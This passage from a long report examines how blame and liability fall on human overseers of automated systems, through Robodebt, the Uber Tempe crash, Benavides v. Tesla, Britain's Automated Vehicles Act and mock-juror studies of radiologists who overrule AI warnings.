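An individual assessment can also cover financial losses, up to $20,000 for distress caused by those losses, and extra damages where the Commonwealth's conduct made the harm worse. The person who lost $2,000 for two years could take the $1,750, which is about eight times the $220 in interest. Someone who lost a home because of the debt would do better with an assessment, but would need evidence. Beach expected the fixed payments to be finished by February 2027 and the assessed ones by July 2028.

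About 116,000 people registered, roughly a third of those eligible to. Anyone who missed the registration deadlines generally receives nothing, and any compensation left over returns to the Commonwealth. Beach did not take the low number of objections, 467 by March 2026, as a sign that people were satisfied. He thought many class members might find any official process difficult. Some objectors argued that the payments did not reflect the harm, and two mothers spoke at the hearing about the sons they had lost.

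### Conduct findings and the anti-corruption investigation

The settlement left open whether any official would face personal consequences. In September 2024, a disciplinary inquiry by the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times in total. Only those still working in the public service could face penalties such as fines or demotion.

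The other route was the National Anti-Corruption Commission, a federal body that investigates serious corruption. In July 2023, the Royal Commission referred six people to it in a sealed chapter of its report: Morrison, Campbell, Musolino, Withnell, Wilson and Catherine Halbert, another Social Services official. In April 2024, the anti-corruption commission decided to take no action. After complaints from the public, its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A former High Court judge, Geoffrey Nettle, reconsidered the decision and recommended an investigation, which began in April 2025 under a deputy commissioner. She heard the six and 33 other witnesses in private.

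The commission published its findings on 11 March 2026 (*NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals*, 2026). It found serious corrupt conduct by Withnell and Wilson and none by the other four. Both findings were for deceiving people who could have checked the scheme, not for raising unlawful debts.

Withnell misled Social Services about the use of averaging. On 26 February 2015, Wilson told Golightly that Social Services would not accept a change in how income was calculated without legislation. At a meeting the next day, Withnell told two Social Services officials that the revised plan would not use averaging. He then had the draft Cabinet proposal changed to match, although he knew that averaging was still essential to the plan. The National Anti-Corruption Commission was not satisfied that he had also meant to mislead Cabinet, because he might by then have believed that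 the scheme was lawful. It thought the most likely explanation for his conduct was exhaustion under Golightly's constant demands, but it did not accept pressure from a superior as an excuse.

On 23 February 2017, Wilson's department answered the Ombudsman's request for its legal advice about averaging but left out the 2014 advice. When he asked again, Wilson approved a reply that she knew was misleading. It suggested that Human Services had changed its plan in response to the earlier concerns, that the changes had removed the need for legislation, and that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal. The commission inferred that she feared severe criticism for allowing the scheme to go ahead.

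The Ombudsman was a second-degree overseer who relied on evidence from the departments he was reviewing. Human Services resumed the scheme after his favourable report. A welfare recipient who received a debt later in 2017 might therefore have argued that Wilson's deception contributed to it, but would have had to show that an honest answer would have led the government to stop the scheme.

Withnell and Wilson disputed the proposed findings. The commission did not refer either to prosecutors, although the offences it considered carry up to five years in prison. It had reached its findings on the balance of probabilities, while a criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt. It could compel them to testify, but prosecutors could not use that testimony against them. Wilson, for example, had acknowledged during the investigation that she had probably removed the 2014 advice. The commission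 thought that, without that admission, a jury could reasonably doubt that she had removed it.

Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains this as a trade-off, in which an anti-corruption body can force people to answer because a criminal court cannot punish them for what they say. It predicts little consequence for the two beyond damage to their reputations. It also criticises a system in which ministers can escape responsibility by saying that nobody advised them of a problem. The Royal Commission had found that Morrison let Cabinet be misled because he did not ask why the need for legislation had disappeared. The anti-corruption commission cleared him, and he welcomed the result in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (Morrison, 2026).

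One victim called the outcome "grossly disappointing", according to AAP's *Grossly disappointing robodebt victim's despair*. Other critics wanted changes to the anti-corruption commission and better protection for whistleblowers, according to The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026). The anti-corruption commission made no recommendations because it considered the reforms after the Royal Commission sufficient. In *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*, three ministers promised to publish the chapter that the Royal Commission had sealed to avoid prejudicing any future lawsuit or prosecution.

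## Drivers who supervise automated vehicles

Rafaela Vasquez is one of the few human overseers convicted of a crime for failing in that role. She was the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, and a judge sentenced her to three years' probation. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. In 2025, a jury in a Florida case about Tesla's Autopilot divided the fault for another death between the driver and Tesla. Britain has passed a law that will protect some people in self-driving cars from prosecution for the way the car drives.

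### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a lit road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A modified Volvo approached at about 45 miles an hour under the control of Uber's experimental software. Vasquez sat alone behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and the software, and to brake or steer in an emergency. Braking or steering would have switched the software off at once, so she was a first-degree overseer.

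The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
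| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down, then up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Switches off when she takes the wheel | Starts to steer |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside crosswalks. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path.

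Uber had added the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the driver time to take over, but the software did not alert her when the pause began. Even after the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, not just to make an impact less severe.

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, including one stretch of 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records contained no such activity. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash.

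### The faults the board found at Uber

The board named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and a failure to deal with automation complacency, which is the loss of attention that sets in when people monitor a system that rarely fails. Vasquez had driven the route 73 times in automated mode. Uber had made such a lapse both more likely and more dangerous:

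- It had disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking while its software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 versions of the crash and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.
- About five months earlier, it had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. The remaining driver also had to record unusual events on the tablet.
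- It had a camera pointing at the driver but rarely checked the recordings. In less than a year, it had caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones, and it dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

The board also listed as contributing factors Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle tests. The board's findings do not determine legal fault, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages.

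### Why only the driver faced a charge

In March 2019, before the board had published its findings, Yavapai County's chief prosecutor, Sheila Polk, concluded that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. She had taken over the review because the prosecutor's office in Maricopa County, where Herzberg died, had worked with Uber on a road safety campaign. The case against the driver went back to Maricopa County, where a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020.

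That charge carried at least a year in prison, according to ABC15, a local television station. Vasquez instead pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge imposed three years of supervised probation, NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports. Under the plea agreement, the conviction could be reduced to a misdemeanour if she completed the probation.

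Endangerment in Arizona means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, so prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant caused a death. The plea therefore avoided a trial in which Vasquez could have argued that Uber's design, rather than her inattention, had caused Herzberg's death.

Herzberg's husband and daughter settled with Uber for an undisclosed sum within two weeks of the crash. Employers usually pay such compensation, but they cannot take on an employee's criminal conviction.

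### The moral crumple zone

The outcome resembles what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human takes the blame for an accident despite having only limited control over the automated system. This protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

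Elish developed the idea from earlier accidents, including the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of an Air France airliner in the Atlantic. John Naughton's Memex post *Moral crumple zones* groups the Uber safety driver with the plant's operators and the airliner's pilots.

Much of the Tempe case supports the comparison. Uber decided to disable the Volvo's automatic braking, delay braking by its own system, and have one person do the work of two. Prosecutors charged only Vasquez, who had no say in those decisions. The software warned her a fifth of a second before the crash, too late for anyone to react.

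The obvious reply is that Vasquez had a clear duty to watch the road and could easily have done so. Uber's rules banned phones, Arizona law prohibits watching video while driving, and her training had covered pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. She did not need the software's warning, because she could have seen Herzberg clearly from the moment the sensors detected her. The operators at Three Mile Island, by contrast, were watching their instruments, which misled them about the state of the reactor.

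This reply is convincing about Vasquez's own fault. Although she had limited control over the software, it was entirely up to her whether to watch a television show. Elish's concept concerns blame that falls on the wrong person, and Vasquez deserved some of the blame in this case.

Her choice to look away does not explain why she alone should bear the blame. Uber relied on her to watch the road as its main safeguard against its software's known weaknesses, but did little to check that she was doing so. The idea of a crumple zone would fit much better if she had put her phone away and her attention had drifted after 19 minutes of uneventful driving. Prosecutors could still have pointed to the two to four seconds in which an attentive driver could have reacted, but she would not have chosen to look away.

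### Benavides v. Tesla

A Florida jury also had to consider both a distracted driver and a questionable design. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on. Autopilot could steer the car and control its speed, but the driver had to keep watching and take over when necessary.

McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the car passed a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The collision killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, notes that Autopilot had detected the stop sign, the parked car and one of the two pedestrians.

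Benavides's family and Angulo argued that the car's design was defective in three ways, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) sets out in opposing them:

- Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for.
- The car had no camera to check whether the driver was paying attention.
- Its automatic braking did not respond to obstacles outside its lane.

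They also claimed that Tesla had given drivers inadequate warnings.

In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) blamed McGee alone. He had kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and he admitted that he would not have crashed if he had paid attention. Tesla also argued that no car sold in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

That last argument is weaker for the other two features than for the braking, because General Motors had sold a Cadillac since 2017 that restricted hands-free driving to mapped motorways and monitored the driver's attention with a camera. Even Uber's test software would start only on roads the company had mapped. If Autopilot had been unavailable on that road, McGee might still have reached for his phone, but he would have known that the car was not steering itself.

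### How the jury divided the fault

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. McGee was not a defendant, because he had already settled a separate claim by the victims, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025).

The percentages matter because of comparative fault, a rule under which a court divides responsibility among everyone who contributed to the harm and adjusts the damages to match. Florida generally makes each wrongdoer pay only its own share. The jury first valued the victims' losses, and the court then applied Tesla's 33 per cent:

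| Claimant | Loss found by the jury | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Benavides's family | $59 million | $19.5 million |
| Dillon Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Total | $129 million | $42.6 million |

The remaining $86.4 million was McGee's share. The victims could not recover it from Tesla, and they had already settled their claims against him. If he paid less than his share, as a private individual almost certainly would have to, they lose the difference.

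The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are not divided by fault. This brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had refused an offer to settle for $60 million.

McGee would have fared much worse under comparative fault if he had been the one suing. If he had lost $1 million and the jury had divided the fault in the same way, he would have received $330,000 under a pure version of the rule. Most states instead bar recovery by claimants who bear most of the fault, and Florida adopted that approach for most negligence claims in 2023. The driver is often the person a crash kills or injures, so Benavides was an unusually good case for the claimants. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, the driver had been drinking and the jury cleared Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot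 Defects*.

The claimants again struggled to get evidence about the machine. Tesla denied having certain crash data, but an outside researcher managed to retrieve it. Electrek reports that the judge imposed sanctions on the company in October 2025 and described its violations as "willful". Tesla had argued in its August motion that the court had already rejected the accusation of bad faith, and that the evidence about missing data had unfairly turned the jury against the company.

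### Tesla's appeal

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, holding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) listed the appeal as pending that summer, and it still appeared undecided late in the year.

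One of the appeal's two main issues is whether Tesla should be liable at all for a crash involving such a careless driver. The Chamber of Commerce argues that manufacturers will leave out new safety features if juries can punish them for not adding more. This concern is reasonable for purely protective features, such as emergency braking. It applies less well to Autopilot, which takes over part of the driving and so gives people a reason to pay less attention.

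In *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, objects to the $200 million in punitive damages because the jury held the driver, McGee, mainly responsible. But the jury could consistently find that McGee contributed more to this crash and that Tesla's conduct deserved punishment, since the company's design choices affected every car it sold.

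Tesla also relies on a Florida law that limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. If that means three times Tesla's own share of the compensation, the limit is about $128 million, which would reduce its total bill to about $170 million. If it means three times the victims' whole loss, the limit is $387 million and the award is within it. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia say the court should adopt Tesla's reading if it does not throw out the award altogether.

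### The user-in-charge in Britain

Under Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government can authorise a car's self-driving feature only if the car can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it. While the feature is on, the person who could take control but is not driving is called the "user-in-charge". Under section 47, the user-in-charge does not commit an offence arising from the way the car is driven.

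Suppose an authorised car is driving itself along a motorway while its user-in-charge watches a film. If the car hits a cyclist on a slip road, prosecutors cannot charge the user-in-charge with careless driving. They could still charge her with an offence that does not concern the driving, such as having no insurance.

A driver loses her immunity if she ignores a transition demand, the car's request that she take over. The car must give her enough time to prepare and keep driving safely in the meantime. If it gives her ten seconds because of roadworks ahead, she remains immune for those ten seconds, then becomes responsible for the driving even if she is still watching a film. The car must also be able to deal safely with her failure to respond, for example by stopping.

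The Act also lets users keep their immunity after the government has changed, suspended or withdrawn the authorisation they rely on, in the circumstances set out in section 51.

Responsibility for the driving passes to an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer, according to the law firm SHMA. The entity does not commit a driving offence in the user's place, but if its cars break the rules, the regulator can fine it, order it to put matters right, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Providing false safety information that leads to a death or serious injury can also be a crime, according to the law firm Ashfords.

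Victims claim compensation under an earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, which requires the car's insurer to pay people injured while the car was driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. A victim in Angulo's position would not have to wait for a jury to divide the blame between a driver and a manufacturer.

None of these protections would have helped Vasquez or McGee, because both were using systems that needed constant supervision. British drivers who use a feature like Autopilot also remain fully responsible, because the Act only excuses drivers for failing to watch when the law no longer requires them to.

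The immunity did not take effect when the Act became law in May 2024, because Parliament left ministers to set the starting date. In 2025, the government set a target of the second half of 2027 for the full system. Much will depend on how strictly it tests cars before authorising them. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* explains that the Act requires safety principles that aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers".

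### Punishment, shared fault or exemption

The case for punishing an overseer is strongest when the person knew what to do, was able to do it and chose not to. An overseer who has no money to pay damages can also still be punished. But Vasquez was convicted more than five years after the crash, long after Uber had changed its practices. By December 2018, the company had put a second person back in each car, kept the Volvo's emergency braking on and installed a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds.

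Shared fault is fairer when the overseer and the designer both contributed to the harm. It gives a manufacturer a reason to plan for inattentive drivers without excusing those drivers. But if the driver cannot pay, the victim may go without the driver's share of the damages, which was $86.4 million in Benavides. The EU's new Product Liability Directive avoids this by making the manufacturer liable for the full damage.

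Exempting drivers from liability makes sense when a system can work safely without supervision, because the company that designed it has far more control over the result than a passenger does. An exemption would have been dangerous in Tempe, where the driver's attention was the last protection against software that could not recognise a pedestrian outside a crosswalk.

The official in the invented benefits case is more like McGee than a user-in-charge, because his department expects him to check the software's recommendation. To exempt him as Britain exempts the user-in-charge, the department would first have to show that the software could safely decide without him, and then take responsibility for the software's mistakes.

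## Radiologists, AI and how jurors and experts assign blame

Unlike Rafaela Vasquez and George McGee, who were not watching the road when their cars crashed, a radiologist can study a scan carefully, overrule an AI system and still be wrong. In experiments, Americans acting as jurors blamed radiologists more for missing an illness if software had found it. German doctors, asked to judge a colleague as a court's expert would, also tended to favour doctors who followed the software's advice. Courts have decided very few real cases of this kind.

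### Why doctors are easier to sue than other overseers

Unlike an insurer's reviewing doctor or the officer in *Jones*, a radiologist who reads a patient's scan can rarely deny owing that patient a duty of care. A patient who sues has usually suffered a physical injury, not just a financial loss. Courts can judge the radiologist's work against the practice of an established profession, and insurance usually covers the damages. CRICO, the insurance programme for Harvard's medical institutions, insures 17,500 physicians and 34 hospitals.

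Radiologists' work also leaves unusually good evidence, because another expert can examine the same image years later. Some institutions store the AI system's findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, so a patient's lawyer may be able to see what the software showed the overseer. The woman in the invented benefits case would struggle to find that out.

A correct AI warning also helps the patient prove causation. Following the warning would have revealed the illness, so a radiologist who dismissed it cannot argue, as the benefits official could, that more care might have changed nothing. The patient still has to prove that earlier treatment would have made a difference.

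Ben Strong, chief medical officer of the American radiology company vRad, found that an average radiologist faces at least one malpractice claim for every 100,000 studies, or about one every seven years (Carey, *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*).

### The standard of care when a doctor overrules the software

Courts once tied the standard of care for doctors closely to customary practice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* that courts now ask what a competent doctor would do with the knowledge and resources available.

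In the United States, a jury usually applies the standard after hearing experts hired by each side. In Germany, judges apply it, but they routinely appoint an independent medical expert whose opinion often settles whether the doctor was at fault.

AI does not yet have a fixed place in the standard of care. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, using AI is not yet customary and failing to use it is not yet negligent. A doctor may be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one.

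In 2019, legal scholars including Nicholson Price analysed eight scenarios and concluded that American doctors would face liability only if they departed from standard care, as AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports. On that view, a doctor who rejects an AI system's unusual dose and gives the usual one would not be liable, even if the unusual dose would have been better. Price and his colleagues worried that the law would discourage doctors from using AI to tailor treatment to the patient.

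Their rule is harder to apply to a missed illness. No guideline specifies what a radiologist should see in a particular image, and competent radiologists sometimes miss things. The dispute is more likely to be about what a careful radiologist does after a warning, such as looking again, asking a colleague or ordering another scan. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) also raises the possibility that a court could treat consulting AI as part of ordinary care if most radiologists come to use it.

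### A missed brain bleed and a missed cancer

In an experiment published in the journal *NEJM AI* in 2025, the Brown University psychologist Michael Bernstein and his colleagues tested how potential jurors respond to such warnings. One group of 652 American adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, leaving the patient with irreversible brain damage. Another 682 read about a missed lung cancer that led to the patient's death.

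The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the case. They then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and counted "no" as siding with the plaintiff. In the terms of a negligence claim, they were asking about breach. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the results:

| What participants read about the AI | Sided with plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with plaintiff, cancer |
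|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of the scans it flags are normal | 48.8% | 73.1% |

A correct warning from the software raised the share of participants who sided against the radiologist by 16.6 percentage points in the bleed case and 13.5 in the cancer case. When the software had also missed the illness, that share was about the same as with no AI. Without information about error rates, the software could therefore hurt the radiologist's defence but did not clearly help it.

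In the bleed case, support for the plaintiff fell by 24.1 points when jurors learned that half of the software's warnings were false alarms. In the cancer case, telling jurors the two error rates lowered support by only 5.6 and 7.1 points. With about 136 people in each version, chance could easily produce differences that small.

Bernstein thinks people tend to believe that AI is "magic and gets everything perfect", according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*. The researchers suggest that reminding jurors that AI makes mistakes leads them to be more forgiving of human mistakes.

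Both error rates are weaker evidence for the radiologist than they sound. If half of the flagged scans are normal, a flag still means an even chance of a brain bleed, which is a strong reason to look again. If only one scan in 100 contains a bleed, a useless program that clears every scan also has an error rate of 1 per cent. Jurors therefore cannot infer from that figure alone that the software is excellent or that a bleed it missed was hard to see. At a real trial, the patient's expert could explain both points to the jury.

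### Reading the scan twice

In March 2026, Bernstein's group published a second experiment in *Nature Health* that tested whether a different routine would protect the radiologist. They gave 282 mock jurors the brain bleed case, in which the software had correctly flagged the scan. In one version, the radiologist looked at the images once, after the warning. In the other, the radiologist read them once before seeing the software's result and again afterwards. In both versions, the radiologist concluded there was no bleed.

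After a single reading, 74.7 per cent of the jurors found that the radiologist had not met the duty of care. After two readings, 52.9 per cent did, close to the 56.3 per cent in the earlier experiment without AI.

Carey suggests that jurors penalised doctors who seemed to "rubber-stamp" an AI finding. That cannot be quite right, because the radiologist who read the scan just one time had overruled the software. Jurors may instead have thought that the radiologist dismissed a warning too quickly. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that the researchers did not explore the jurors' reasons.

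The two versions also differed in two ways. The radiologist who read the scan twice looked more often and formed an opinion before the software could influence it, so the experiment cannot show whether two readings after the warning would have worked as well. AJMC (2026) notes that it is also unknown whether double reading reduces blame when the software misses the illness.

### How German doctors judge a colleague

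Medical experts might be expected to overestimate AI less than ordinary jurors do. Tacconelli and colleagues tested this in the United States and Germany by extending an earlier American experiment. In that experiment, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 US adults assessed a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's advice. They favoured doctors who accepted advice to give standard care. When the advice was non-standard, accepting it made no meaningful difference.

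Tacconelli and colleagues used the same story, in which a woman with ovarian cancer suffers harm from her chemotherapy. They varied whether the hospital's AI system recommended a standard or non-standard dose, and whether the doctor accepted the recommendation. They recruited participants in 2023 and 2024 and excluded those who failed attention checks or did not finish. This left 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors from four university hospitals.

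The lay participants imagined being jurors, and the doctors imagined being medical experts in the case. All of them learned that the treatment had caused the harm, so only the doctor's conduct was in dispute. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision:

| Dose the doctor gave | AI's recommendation | US adults | German doctors | German adults |
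|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard, accepted | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Non-standard, rejected | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Non-standard | Non-standard, accepted | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard | Standard, rejected | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

The article gives the German doctors' 6.07 as "60.07", an obvious misprint.

All three groups rated the doctor higher for accepting standard advice than for rejecting it. But a doctor who rejects standard advice also departs from standard care, so isolating the AI's effect requires comparing doctors who gave the same dose. In that comparison, US adults rated the doctor 0.42 points higher when the AI supported the dose, whether or not the dose was standard.

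The software's support for a non-standard dose added 0.76 points to German doctors' ratings. For a standard dose, the difference was 0.24 points, which was not statistically significant. The doctors apparently saw an AI recommendation as a good reason to depart from normal practice. German adults hardly did, as such support added only 0.07 points to their rating of a non-standard dose.

Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that people in all three groups valued both standard care and agreement with the AI. For non-standard advice, they found the ratings for accepting and rejecting it statistically equivalent. The evidence for this equivalence is good among US adults but weak among German doctors. With only 248 doctors in the sample, they could plausibly have rated accepting non-standard advice up to 0.67 points higher than rejecting it, almost as large as the 0.72-point difference for standard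 advice. The doctors may therefore have simply favoured whoever followed the AI, whether or not its advice was standard.

Either way, the results give little support to Price's worry that the law will punish doctors for following unusual AI advice. They also suggest that a court-appointed expert might not protect a doctor who overruled the software. German doctors were more lenient overall, rating the decisions 0.67 points higher than US adults did, but still gave their lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice.

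### From mock jurors to real verdicts

The percentages in these experiments do not predict how often patients would win in court. Real jurors hear witnesses and experts from both sides and discuss the case before they decide. They must also consider causation and the amount of damages. In Tacconelli's study, every average rating was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants leaned towards finding each decision reasonable. The German doctors may also have had less experience of legal disputes than court-appointed experts.

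The differences between versions are more reliable because the researchers assigned people at random and changed little else. A correct AI warning would probably hurt a radiologist's defence at a real trial too, though the effect may not be exactly 16.6 points.

A real trial also gives jurors context that a short description leaves out. Carey's *Radiologists navigate perilous malpractice trends* describes a Pennsylvania case without AI in which a radiologist did not identify a lesion in Vijendra Shenoy's chest wall that later proved to be cancer. The tumour went undetected for two years, and Shenoy died. The jury sided with the radiologist, and an appeal court upheld the verdict. An oral surgeon had ordered the scan to investigate pain and swelling in the jaw, which may make the miss easier to understand.

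Seeing the scan at trial could make jurors harsher. Bernstein's participants only read about the bleed, whereas a patient's lawyer could show jurors the scan with the software's mark on it. The radiologist Leonard Berlin, quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, observed that it is difficult to excuse a specialist for missing something once jurors can see it themselves.

Few rulings exist to test these predictions. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama case about a death after screening for heart abnormalities, in which the software's developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. The ruling suggests that a developer can leave the legal risk with the overseer by contract, but it does not show how a jury would judge a doctor who overruled the software.

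NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the National Health Service in England, has received its first in which AI is a possible factor, and the General Medical Council has received referrals about doctors' misuse of AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports this, citing a September 2026 article by Daniel Sokol. The outcomes of these claims are not yet known.

*Legal and Ethical Challenges in Integrating AI Into Clinical Practice* reports that an organisation serving about 95 per cent of Canada's practising physicians received 46 requests from doctors for advice about AI between March 2023 and February 2025. The number of actual claims may have been much smaller.

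A Chinese study of AI in children's medicine, *Research on intellectual property rights and legal liability definition of artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis*, examined 17 disputes and concluded that liability had been placed on the wrong party in 11. Its figures are unreliable because it describes 12 of the disputes as misdiagnoses but lists causes of misdiagnosis for all 17.

The small number of rulings does not mean that doctors are safe from liability. Berlin found that the first American lawsuit over ultrasound came more than ten years after its introduction, the first over CT after eight years and the first over MRI after four. Most malpractice claims also end in private settlements, which produce no ruling. Insurers may see a trend first, since CRICO's database includes about a third of US malpractice cases, even those that ended without a payment.

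The experiments could affect settlements before any court confirms their results. If a hospital's lawyers expect a jury to take an ignored AI warning seriously, they have a reason to offer the patient more money.

### Agreeing with the machine

A radiologist who knows these results has a reason to follow an AI warning even when the scan looks normal. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, told Penn State that radiologists may feel "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". Bernstein expects more defensive medicine, in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. In a survey of breast radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, over 52 per cent named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

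The rules at a branch of Shenzhen Traditional Chinese Medicine Hospital create a similar incentive. A clinician who overrides a correct AI recommendation is liable for any resulting harm, according to *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine*. If the AI and the clinician are both wrong, the hospital, the developer and independent experts review how to share the liability. An unsure clinician can therefore reduce their own risk by agreeing with the software.

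Suppose software flags 20 scans that a radiologist believes are normal, and she is right about 19. If she dismisses every warning, one patient goes without treatment and has strong evidence for a lawsuit. If she orders another test for all 20, she finds that patient's illness, but 19 people have a test they did not need. Whether the extra testing helps patients overall depends on the illness.

Extra tests may well be worthwhile for a suspected brain bleed, because another scan is quick and a missed bleed can cause permanent damage. In breast screening, the same policy would recall 19 healthy women, some of whom might have a biopsy. The threat of a lawsuit encourages the extra test in both cases, because a patient whose illness was missed is much more likely to sue than one who had an unnecessary scan.

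Doctors often cannot tell at the time whether they were right to disagree with the software. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a German research team could not yet tell whether radiologists who rejected the software's safety alerts had missed cancers or spared women needless tests. They planned to follow the patients for two to three years to find out. If most of the rejections turn out to be correct, pressure to accept the alerts would do more harm than good.

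Radiologists also have a weak incentive to avoid relying too much on the software when it wrongly clears a scan. Bernstein told AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026) that an AI mistake can cause radiologists to make errors they would not have made alone. In the German screening programme, radiologists spent less time on scans that the software had tagged as normal. Yet jurors in Bernstein's first experiment were no harsher on a radiologist when the software had missed the illness too. A radiologist who relies too much on a false "normal" result faces little extra risk of blame, although the patient goes untreated.

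### Documenting a second look

Reading the scan before seeing the AI result is better for patients, because the software cannot influence the first opinion. Reading in this order takes longer, and Bernstein thinks each practice has to weigh the extra time against the lower legal risk.

vRad uses a cheaper version. It runs its AI check only after a radiologist has signed the report. If the software's finding differs from the report, a second radiologist reviews the case and can send it back for another look, but the first radiologist decides whether to change the report. This limits the extra work to disputed cases. It also creates a detailed record of the disagreement. If the first radiologist refuses to change a mistaken report, the patient's lawyer could point to warnings from both the software and a colleague.

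*Augmentation or erosion?* recommends that clinicians record why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation. A note such as "bright area matches old calcification on last year's scan" gives a court something to assess and lets the hospital learn from disagreements. But a note reading "images reviewed twice" may prove little. In the *Nature Health* experiment, jurors were more lenient after two readings even though the second reading did not help the patient. A hospital could seek the same leniency by adding a standard sentence to every report. As with Uber's two approvals, the record should show what the reviewer considered and how long the review took.

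### The American Medical Association's proposed shield

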